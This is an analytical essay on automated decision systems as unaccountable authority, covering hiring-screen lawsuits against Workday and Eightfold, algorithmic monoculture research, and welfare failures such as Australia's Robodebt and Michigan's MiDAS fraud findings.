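# Automated Decision Systems as Hidden Authority over Everyday Life

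## The claim, and how automated decision systems work

An automated decision system is software whose output decides, or strongly shapes, how an organisation treats a person. The output may be a number, a place in a ranking, a warning flag or a yes or no. Lenders use these systems to approve loans, welfare agencies to work out who qualifies for food aid, insurers to approve or refuse medical treatment, and online platforms to pick what each user sees. Some use machine learning, but many don't. A table of rules that a state programmer wrote twenty years ago also counts if a family's benefits depend on it.

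The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people. The vendor is the company that builds the software and sells or licenses it. The affected person is whoever the output is about, and may never have heard of the vendor.

Since at least 2008, when the legal scholar Danielle Citron published *Technological Due Process*, critics have argued that automated decision systems amount to a kind of rule over ordinary life. The popular slogan is that the silent AI overlord is already here. It means that while people worry about a machine that might one day take control, more mundane software already determines who gets a loan or keeps their health cover. The slogan is vague, but the argument behind it has five steps.

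### The argument

1. Automated decision systems decide, or strongly shape, who gets access to things like jobs, credit and benefits, how institutions judge people, and what people see.
2. This is authority over people, meaning a standing power to settle how others fare, and more than an organisation's use of a tool.
3. The people under this authority mostly cannot see it. They cannot find out that a system exists, or what its rules are, or why it produced the output it did.
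4. Nobody visibly answers for it.
5. So it is illegitimate, unless the organisations behind it make it transparent and give people a practical way to contest it.

The claim about influence is empirical and can be true of some systems and false of others. More data would not settle the claim about authority. A thermometer strongly influences whether a school sends a child home, but nobody thinks it governs the child, so anyone who claims that a credit score governs people needs to explain how it differs from a thermometer.

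Whether a system is hidden is also a separate question from whether anyone is accountable for it. A council could publish the exact points formula it uses to allocate housing, but offer no appeal and make no official responsible for the results. A minister could lose office over the mistakes of a tax office's fraud model even if the model were kept secret.

The conclusion depends on a moral assumption that the slogan omits, that whoever holds standing power over people must be able to justify it to them. Someone who thinks a private lender owes rejected applicants no reasons can accept the earlier steps and still reject the conclusion. This objection mostly fails for public agencies. In US law, an agency that takes away a person's benefits generally owes that person notice and a chance to object, which is why Citron could base a case against government software on existing constitutional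 doctrine.

The "unless" also makes the conclusion depend on remedies that work. If disclosure and appeals change little in practice, the argument becomes more severe.

### One overlord or many systems

The five steps don't require software to want anything, or the systems to be parts of a single whole. A lender's score may rule someone out, an insurer may then quote them a high price, and an employer may rank them low, even if the three organisations have never communicated. This differs from an overlord in the literal sense, which is a single agent with a will of its own. Critics sometimes write as though they meant the literal sense. For example, a post on the privacy blog TeachPrivacy describes algorithms that "rule over us".

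*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes a government that AI is changing piece by piece, largely without the public's notice or consent, rather than the "singular technological overlord" of film. According to Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore is interested in how the machines in robot stories got so much power and who gave it to them, which the films skip. Most of the systems discussed here got their power when a manager or an agency bought them to save money.

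Power without a ruler may still be a form of rule. Markets suggest that uncoordinated choices can at least determine who gets what. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue that machine learning sorts people into classes like a bureaucracy, and allocates things and adjusts itself as it goes like a market. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, makes a similar point about online feeds in *Myth* (2021). What a user sees results from relations among users, platforms, programmers, data and interfaces, and the institute rejects both the idea that an algorithm decides it alone and the idea that the algorithm is just a mirror.

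This modest reading is more plausible than the literal one. But if nobody is in charge of the whole, nobody can answer for it, so the charge of illegitimacy has to be made against each deployer separately, based on the facts of its own system.

Systems with many owners can still come from only a few suppliers. Citron reported that 38 US states had hired outside contractors to build and oversee their computer systems for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Twenty of those states had hired the same firm, EDS. A supplier can repeat its habits and mistakes across its customers, even if they have no common plan. Schneier and Sanders are fairly relaxed about an individual judge choosing an AI tool, but they worry about one large company's product spreading through the whole judiciary.

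### The parts of a system

Most automated decision systems have the same basic parts: data about a person, a rule or model that processes the data, a score, a threshold or sort order, an action, and a record.

An automated decision system starts with data. A lender's system might use an application form and a file of past debts. Some systems first have to work out whether two files describe the same person. US schools, for example, match the names of enrolled pupils against those of families on certain benefits, and the software signs the matching children up for free lunches without an application.

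Data collection can decide a case before the system applies any rule. Citron recounts that in 2005, Florida's online application for public assistance made people choose their status from a menu that had no entry for relatives applying on a child's behalf, though state law entitled them to apply. Because the website was the only way to apply, eligibility workers could not accept their applications, and Florida agreed to change the form only when it settled a lawsuit. Colorado's benefits website sent people in an emergency to a telephone line with nine options, none of which covered food stamps or Medicaid.

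The **rule or model** turns the data into an output, often a **score**, which is a number the system computes about the person. A lender's score typically stands for the probability $p$ that the applicant will fail to repay.

**Threshold.** A score does nothing until someone decides where treatment changes. Suppose a lender earns $G$ on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $L$ on one that the borrower does not. Lending pays on average when $(1-p)G > pL$, which rearranges to

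$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

With $G = 100$ and $L = 900$, the lender should approve everyone whose risk is below 10%. If the lender's own borrowing costs rise and $G$ falls to 50, the cut-off drops to about 5.3%. The lender now refuses an applicant with a risk of 8% whom it would have approved the month before, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The threshold therefore depends on the deployer's goals and finances, though it is easy to mistake for a fact about the applicant.

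Some systems rank cases instead of applying a cut-off. A caseworker with time for fifty files reads the top fifty, so each person's treatment depends on who else is in the pile.

**Action.** Sometimes the output takes effect directly, as with the school lunches. Citron contrasts these fully automated systems with mixed ones, in which people take part. In some mixed systems, the software acts first and a person may review the result later. If a medical provider bills Medicaid for twelve services where state policy normally covers ten, the software pays for ten without checking for exceptional circumstances, and the provider can then ask for a review. In others, a person takes part earlier. Florida's workers interviewed applicants by telephone to judge whether they faced a "hardship" and typed in the answer. In Colorado and Texas, the software recommended a decision and a worker issued it.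 Other systems only advise, such as websites that tell citizens which services they might qualify for.

A good record of an automated decision, which programmers call an audit trail, lets someone reconstruct which facts and rules led to the result. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no such record of the many small decisions inside each case, so a family that lost its food stamps could not tell whether the software had used the wrong facts about them or the wrong law. In other systems a record exists, but the affected person cannot see it. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that it was computing a terror-risk score for international travellers. It planned to keep each assessment for fifteen years, but travellers could not see their assessments or the reasons for them.

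### Four kinds of rule or model

Automated decision systems use different methods to turn data into an output, and the method affects how a system goes wrong and how hard the error is to find.

The oldest automated decision systems use hand-written rules. Someone reads a law or a company policy and translates it into instructions such as "if income is above this limit, refuse". These systems are commonly used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. The translation is harder than it sounds. Under the US rules that Citron describes, unemployed adults without children could get food stamps for only three months, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer in a hurry will be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

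Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the Colorado Benefits Management System, which produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. One rule refused Medicaid to people who had breast or cervical cancer if they earned or owned too much, although neither state nor federal law set such limits. A Denver newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, but it was not corrected until March 2007. In the meantime, eligibility workers entered fictitious data to get around the errors. None of this involved machine learning, and anyone with access to the rule tables could in principle have read them. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later law article, attributes incorrect rules in benefits systems to mistakes and inattention more often than to malice.

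A statistical scorecard replaces the question of what the law says with a question about what similar people did in the past. Credit scoring is the familiar example, and credit risk comes first among the predictions that Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, discuss. In a common version, the analyst takes the records of past borrowers and fits a formula such as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n,$$

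where $p$ is the chance of default, each $x$ is a fact about the borrower (the number of missed payments, say), and each $b$ is a weight that makes the formula match the past as closely as possible. The analyst then rescales the weights into points. The finished card may fit on one page, so a lender can say exactly how many points a missed payment costs. What the card cannot say is whether this particular borrower, who perhaps missed the payment while in hospital, will miss another.

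Machine-learned models are also fitted to past data, but they have far more adjustable numbers, and no person chooses how they combine the facts. Spam filters and many card payment checks work this way. An October 2025 opinion piece from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ describes AI arriving as "paperwork, queues, and menus", for example by picking which email a person sees first or moving a chest X-ray up a list. The vendor of a large model can know every number in the model and still be unable to explain in a sentence why one payment failed the check. In 2016, the media scholar Alison Powell of the London School of Economics observed that even a corporation may be unable to trace a result back to its mathematical basis.

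Language models, the systems behind chatbots, take in ordinary text and produce more of it. A customer-service department can paste a complaint into one and ask whether it merits a refund. The process may involve no score or threshold, and slightly rewording the question can change the answer. The only record may be someone's chat history. Schneier and Sanders give the example of Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who began in 2024 to consult AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. A judge may have no duty to disclose such use. Whether the chatbot is then part of an automated decision system depends on how much its output shapes the ruling, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

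### How the argument developed

Citron's 2008 article was mainly about procedure in government. American law checked agencies in two ways. An agency deciding one person's case owed that person notice and a hearing, and an agency making a general rule usually had to let the public comment first. Citron argued that software both makes rules and decides cases, without either check. A programmer who mistranslates a policy has in effect made a new rule, which the computer then applies to thousands of people who never hear of it. Citron granted that automation could lower costs, apply the same reading of the rules in every case, and reduce trips to government offices. Citron's boldest claim, that automated systems "have become the primary decision makers", doesn't quite fit the article's own examples of software that only recommends, but Citron replies that officials tend to presume the computer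 is right.

The word "authority" comes from "algorithmic authority," a term the internet writer Clay Shirky coined in a 2009 essay that P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* reproduces at length. Shirky was writing about processes like Google search and Wikipedia, which combine unvetted sources without an editor approving the result. People come to trust such a process because its results are good. Once they notice that everyone around them trusts it too, checking Wikipedia counts as answering the question. Shirky sees authority as simply this kind of social agreement.

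Wikipedia has authority over belief, and a reader who distrusts it can close the page. A credit score has coercive authority, because a lender can use it to refuse a loan whether or not the applicant trusts it. The overlord argument depends on coercive authority, but some of its plausibility comes from authority over belief.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale did much to move the idea from one to the other. In *Assessing Algorithmic Authority*, a reply to Shirky on the law blog Madisonian, he pointed out that Google's algorithms were trade secrets and argued that once a private company becomes important enough, "its own secret laws deserve at least some scrutiny". Pasquale (2015), in *The Black Box Society*, then examined reputation, search and finance together, extending to the private sector a complaint Citron had made about the state. The book concludes that internet and finance firms now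 set the standards for judging people and businesses, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's review, *The Black Box Society*.

Powell warned early on that calling algorithms black boxes may make them look all-knowing, when the data that brokers trade may not even be correct. This is a fair warning about tone, but it does little to help someone who is refused because of a false record.

The recent restatements of the claim disagree with each other. Schneier and Sanders hold that people are already governed "with" AI and will not be fully governed "by" it any time soon. They see AI as increasing the power of whoever holds it, and their leading example is American private insurers' use of algorithms to approve and deny care. In a comment on their essay, a reader named Jordan Brown objected that insurers were denying care long before AI, and that where to draw the line matters more than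 the machinery for applying it. Colorado is a good counterexample because the software there applied a different line from the one legislators had drawn.

Lepore goes further than Schneier and Sanders on some points but weakens the argument on another. Her New Yorker essay, *The Artificial State* (2024), defined the term as a communications infrastructure that strategists and companies use to organise and automate political debate. Her 2026 book, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, broadened the definition to "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations", as quoted in Szalai's *Rule by automation* (2026). According to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* (2026), the book argues that a handful of billionaires steer what looks like a machine-driven system. Yet in the 2024 essay Lepore insists that the artificial state is neither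 a conspiracy nor secret. If that is right, the claim that this authority is hidden needs narrowing. It is common knowledge that lenders use scores, but applicants usually cannot find out specifics, such as which file the lender looked at or what decided the result.

Two of Lepore's critics question what she is comparing automation with. Szalai finds her portrait of the democracy that automation is replacing close to sentimental. Engineering Ethics Blog's *How Artificial Is the Artificial State?* (2024) asks what standard Lepore used in her earlier essay. The question applies to the whole overlord argument, because human clerks also make mistakes and fail to explain them. Error rates before and after automation are sometimes available. Citron reports that about 2.9% of Colorado's food stamp decisions were wrong before the new system went live, and 7.4% a year after, when the national rate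 was 5.5%.

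## Access: software that screens job applicants

Gatekeeping is control over who reaches the next stage of a process. If a receptionist throws away half the applications for a job, the people who sent them can't get the job, no matter who makes the final decision. Hiring is therefore a useful test of the first step of the overlord argument, that software decides or strongly shapes who gets access to things like jobs. Critics claim that software influences which applications a person ever reads, but few claim that it chooses who is hired.

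### How a screening tool works

Workday, an American company that sells personnel software, offers a tool called Candidate Skills Match. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) includes Workday's description of it. The tool breaks up the text of the job posting and the applicant's CV, picks out the skills in each, and works out how far the two sets match. The employer sees a grade of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a note that the score is pending or that the tool could not produce one.

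A crude matcher would count how many of the skills in the advertisement also appear in the CV. If the advertisement lists eight and the CV mentions six, the score is 75%. Someone who has all eight skills but describes two of them in unusual words also gets 75%, and someone who copies the advertisement's list into their CV gets 100%.

Other tools do not use the CV. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built a model for each client, training it to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job from random profiles in the company's database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the standard version a score above 0.5 meant "recommend".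 In effect, applicants passed by playing like the current staff, and the client influenced the model mainly by choosing which staff to use.

An employer can use a score to filter applicants or to rank them, and the effects can be much the same. The average position in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications, and the models recommended about 58% of them, or about 1,400. If the employer ranks those 1,400 and reads only the top hundred, it turns away most of the applicants the models recommended.

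### How many employers use them

The usual figure for employers that screen job applicants with software is about 90%, but those who quote it credit different sources. Bommasani and colleagues apply it to US employers and cite a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), an interview about their study, credits it to the World Economic Forum. *Humanless Resources*, by the campaign group Privacy International, gives it as an estimate for employers in general. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), puts the figure at more than 80% of US employers and nearly all of the Fortune 500, citing unnamed surveys.

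None of these figures is broken down by hiring stage, so they cannot show how many employers let software reject people before a recruiter looks at their applications. They also seem to include both simple ranking tools and language models without distinguishing them.

Employers can also buy the software without switching on its AI. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Applicants suing the company described their applications to some 600 employers, and by Workday's count only 112 of those, fewer than one in five, had enabled one of the AI features in dispute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The employers are not a random sample and Workday is the defendant, but the count is a reason to doubt that 90% of employers use machine learning to screen applicants.

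The best evidence on how hiring stages differ comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). ICO's *Key findings* describes a tension between making hiring efficient and keeping people meaningfully involved in each decision, which was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates. The evidence came from voluntary engagement rather than an audit, as ICO's *Recruitment rewired* notes, so employers with worse practices may have stayed away.

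### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features, and every one turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. Four other people over 40 joined the lawsuit and said they had submitted hundreds of applications with almost no success. Each reported at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they met.

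The case is mostly about disparate impact, where a practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. A plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice, and show that it caused the disparity. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported.

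Because Workday was not the employer in any of these applications, Mobley argued that it is liable as the employers' agent, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In July 2024, Lin let the argument proceed. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, employers had handed part of the traditional work of hiring, including rejecting people, to Workday's tools. She contrasted this with an employer who sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and ignores everyone above a cut-off. The spreadsheet's maker is not liable in that case, because the employer chose the criterion. A vendor's liability under this theory therefore depends on how much of the judgement its software contributes.

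In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must opt into, on the age claim. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, that each employer decides whether to switch the features on, and that applicants' qualifications vary too much to treat them as a group. Lin replied that Mobley had identified a "unified policy", the use of Workday's recommendation system, and that whether this system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for the whole group, even if some employers pay more attention to the scores than others.

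The standard at this stage was low. Lin asked only whether the allegations were plausible, and the only consequence was a notice inviting applicants to join the lawsuit. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin did not consider the breadth of the alleged discrimination a reason to withhold the notice. Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, gave applicants until 7 March 2026 to join, and more than 15,000 did.

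Workday also argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin rejected this in March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). On 22 June she refused to dismiss most of a revised version of the lawsuit. Maatman, Brown and Underwood go through the ruling claim by claim in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, Workday can be held liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin also kept a disability claim alleging that the software picks up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that treated Workday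 as an employer, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

Workday calls the claims false. It told Claims Journal that its tools don't make hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications, and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny summarises the two filings. Workday now disputes that there was a unified policy, citing evidence about three features, Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch. It says that two different companies built them on different data and that each customer configures them separately. It also says that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them, and that applicants got the same results, rejection or silence, whether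 or not the employer had enabled a disputed feature.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A proper test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants with the feature on and off. A bigger problem for the plaintiffs is that, according to Workday, the data the two sides exchanged does not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

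### Kistler v. Eightfold

A lawsuit against another vendor, Eightfold AI, avoids the difficulty of proving bias. Erin Kistler and another applicant sued the company in a California state court in January 2026 over scores they say it compiled in secret. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes a platform that predicts whether applicants will suit a job and gives them labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before a person reads the application. According to a ClassAction.org summary, *Lawsuit Claims Eightfold AI Unlawfully Collects Job Applicants' Data*, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold's language model draws on "billions of data points" from across the internet.

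The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that this would bring the score under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the US law on credit files, which gives people rights to notice and correction. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs would need to show only that Eightfold compiled reports without following the law's procedures, not that a score was biased or wrong. The Review puts damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. For a million applicants with one such violation each, damages would total $100 million to $1 billion. Kistler said, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me".

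Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. In April 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a credit bureau (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The question was still open when Mills wrote about the case on 1 October (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

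The two sides disagree partly about a fact, which is where Eightfold got its data. The company looks more like Lin's spreadsheet maker if it only processes what applicants submit, but the comparison with a credit bureau is much stronger if it gathers information about them elsewhere and sells employers an assessment.

### Testing the same CV repeatedly

Applicants cannot inspect these systems, but anyone can sign up as an employer. In January and February 2026, Privacy International used free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and it published the results in July. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes ten identical openings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, with text taken from the group's own past advertisements. The testers created ten fictitious candidates for each role, all with the same CV, and sent one candidate to each opening. They repeated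 the exercise with CVs that ChatGPT wrote from the job descriptions, and also gave scripted answers to Talenteria's automated video interviewer. Any difference in scores within a set could therefore not be due to the applicant.

| Identical input | Platform | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal officer's CV | Talenteria | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Technologist's CV | Talenteria | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
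| ChatGPT's technologist CV | Manatal | 55% | 78% |
| Legal officer's interview answers | Talenteria | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |

Manatal was steadier with the human-written CV, and gave eight of the ten technologists 28%. On Talenteria, a cut-off of 6 would reject the legal officer on some tries but not on others. When the testers set that cut-off in a second round, the filter applied it inconsistently. It put two technologists with a score of 2.83 in the reject folder, but not others with the same score.

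Some of the scores were hard to justify. When the testers added proficiency in a United Nations language to Manatal's criteria for the legal officer job, the match rose from 60% to 70%, even though the CVs listed no language qualifications. Talenteria uses "knockout questions", which disqualify applicants who answer badly. A candidate who listed C++, Python, JavaScript, Rust and SQL got one star out of four because the answer left out Java and C# and included languages that the testers had not listed.

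Both platforms preferred ChatGPT's CVs, even though these had blank placeholders where a degree should have been. Privacy International calls this "AI favouritism", but the test cannot show whether the platforms preferred AI writing or the wording of the job advertisement, which ChatGPT had been told to work from. The group itself suggests keyword matching as a possible cause. Either preference may affect an honest applicant in the same way.

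Manatal did not reply to the findings. Talenteria acknowledged that such scoring can vary, in a response that Privacy International (2026) published. It said that it had since updated its models and scoring and now let recruiters override a score. It also said that employers should not reject applicants solely on the basis of its product, and that knockout questions were for strict requirements such as a licence or permission to work.

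The tests covered trial versions of two platforms, using two roles and a handful of CVs, and at least one vendor has since changed its trial version. They show that the scores were unreliable, but no real employer was using them, so the tests can't show how often a real applicant missed an interview as a result.

### When many employers share a vendor

An applicant rejected because of an unreliable score at one company can try elsewhere, but that may not help if the other companies use the same system. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

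Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and someone applies to all ten. If the ten screens are independent of each other, the chance that every one of them rejects this person is

$$0.5^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Suppose ten employers each reject exactly half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 98 out of 100,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected everywhere. If all ten run the same screen on the same data, 50,000 will be. The average applicant passes five screens in both cases, and each employer's rejection rate is the same, so an inspector who checked the employers one at a time would see no difference.

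Partial sharing does much less damage. If five of the ten use the shared screen and the others choose independently, the chance of rejection everywhere is $0.5 \times 0.5^5$, or about 1.6%. If nine share it, the chance is 25%.

The example also suggests a benefit to the inconsistency Privacy International found. A shared screen that gives the same CV 5.5 for one employer and 7.23 for another will leave fewer people rejected by every employer than a perfectly consistent screen would. More consistent scores would be fairer within each company, but any applicant the screen was wrong about would then get the wrong result every time.

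The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary decisions become a special moral concern when the same algorithm, or several based on the same data, excludes a person from a broad range of opportunities. A single arbitrary decision usually isn't one. Their argument also covers people whom discrimination law does not protect. If a model marks down everyone with an unusual CV layout, the same people lose each time it is used, even if no protected group suffers more than another.

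Bommasani, Creel and their colleagues looked for this pattern in pymetrics records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. For each number of applications, the researchers also calculated how many people would be rejected everywhere if the decisions were independent but each position kept its own rejection rate. The actual number was always higher. As a rough guide, if every screen independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the dataset's average, about one person in 6,000 would be rejected by all ten, compared with the one in 25 observed.

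One cause was that companies shared 42 of the models, so someone could get an identical score from two employers. But few people applied to two employers with the same model. More often, different models judged the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for up to 330 days.

Some applicants may be rejected everywhere because they are weaker candidates, whom even ten independent recruiters would all reject. The researchers cannot rule this out because they had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compared the pymetrics records with an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms that did not all use the same vendor. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as it would be if firms decided independently. The comparison does not settle the question, because Kline's team designed the applications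 to be equally appealing, and a pool with no weak candidates would show little correlation whoever did the screening.

In a simulation, Bommasani's team ran 939 of the real applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Every applicant passed at least 52, though many had failed everywhere they actually applied. When the team limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing them all below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

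This is good evidence that software strongly shaped access to jobs at pymetrics' clients. No recruiter could read 2,404 applications for every position, and the researchers treat a failed screen as close to a rejection, though they could not observe what hiring managers did next. The evidence is weaker for Workday, whose tools mostly assess CVs rather than game results and whose customers may ignore the grades.

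### Are human recruiters any better?

Human recruiters are also biased and inconsistent. In the Kline experiment, employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. A 2017 analysis of earlier field experiments by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues found no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time. Some research reviewed by Bommasani and colleagues suggests that employers find better or less conventional candidates when they follow an algorithm's recommendations, but one study found that people discriminated more with algorithmic advice than without it. These findings don't settle whether people or software screen applicants better, partly because some of the firms in Kline's experiment probably used screening software.

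Privacy International replies to the objection that a recruiter can at least explain a decision. This is not very convincing, since rejected applicants seldom hear the explanation, and it may not be the real reason. The ten-employer example gives a better answer. Recruiters who disagree give an applicant several real chances, and a prejudiced recruiter at one firm has no power at the next. This advantage would shrink if all recruiters had the same prejudice.

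A central vendor has an advantage too, because it can find a fault and correct it for every client at once, while a hundred firms would each have to deal with their own prejudiced recruiters. But a fault may not show in the vendor's overall figures. pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its models, which recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall. That is a ratio of 0.90, and US regulators generally look closer only when the ratio falls below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately, because US guidelines define discrimination by position. About 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have passed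 the screening.

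## Judgement: scores that mark people as suspect

An automated judgement is an output that amounts to a claim about what a person is or will do, such as that a claimant committed fraud, that a defendant will miss a court date, or that someone owes the government A$5,000. Unlike a hiring screen, which can keep an applicant from getting a job without accusing them of anything, an automated judgement often serves as an accusation, and agencies act on it by stopping payments or seizing money.

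Welfare is a good place to test whether software shapes how institutions judge people, because courts and official inquiries have examined several welfare systems in detail.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment on compensation for the victims, describes how it worked. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why or be held to owe a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

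The flaw was in the averaging, because the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, and claims benefits in the other 13, when they earn nothing. Averaging shows an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The person truthfully reported no income and received A$550. On an income of A$1,000, they should have received only

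$$550 - 0.5 \times (1000 - 150) = 125.$$

The software therefore finds an overpayment of A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total. The real overpayment is zero.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year. But Peter Whiteford, an expert for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits don't work standard hours, and that students' academic year doesn't line up with the tax year.

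The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. This didn't need advanced AI, because a clerk could have done the same division by hand. Automation let the government apply it to hundreds of thousands of people.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that income would be assessed the same way as before. A tribunal later rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government kept using it until late 2019, when the Federal Court found the method unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism", SBS reported.

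Victims first received a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. The inquiry then published documents suggesting that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care whether it was, and the victims' lawyers used those documents to seek more. On 23 June 2026, Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which up to A$475 million is compensation. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which means an average of up to about A$3,800 each before deductions. Many will take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, while others can seek more by documenting their losses. The settlement also covers some people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

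Cabinet had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan used similar arithmetic to make the more serious accusation of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency relied on software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had committed it. According to the plaintiffs' account in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS spread a worker's earnings evenly across each quarter, so a person who truthfully reported a week without pay could appear to have hidden income. The plaintiffs said the software then sent the person a multiple-choice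 questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits.

Certain answers, or no answer within ten days, automatically led to a finding of fraud. The questionnaires went to online accounts that many people no longer used, sometimes years after their benefits had ended. Fraud requires intent, and the software had no direct evidence of intent, so it counted a missing reply as proof. Justia's summary of a later appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), confirms that an unreturned questionnaire led to a fraud finding.

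The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, which also had to be repaid, so $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund receiving these penalties grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

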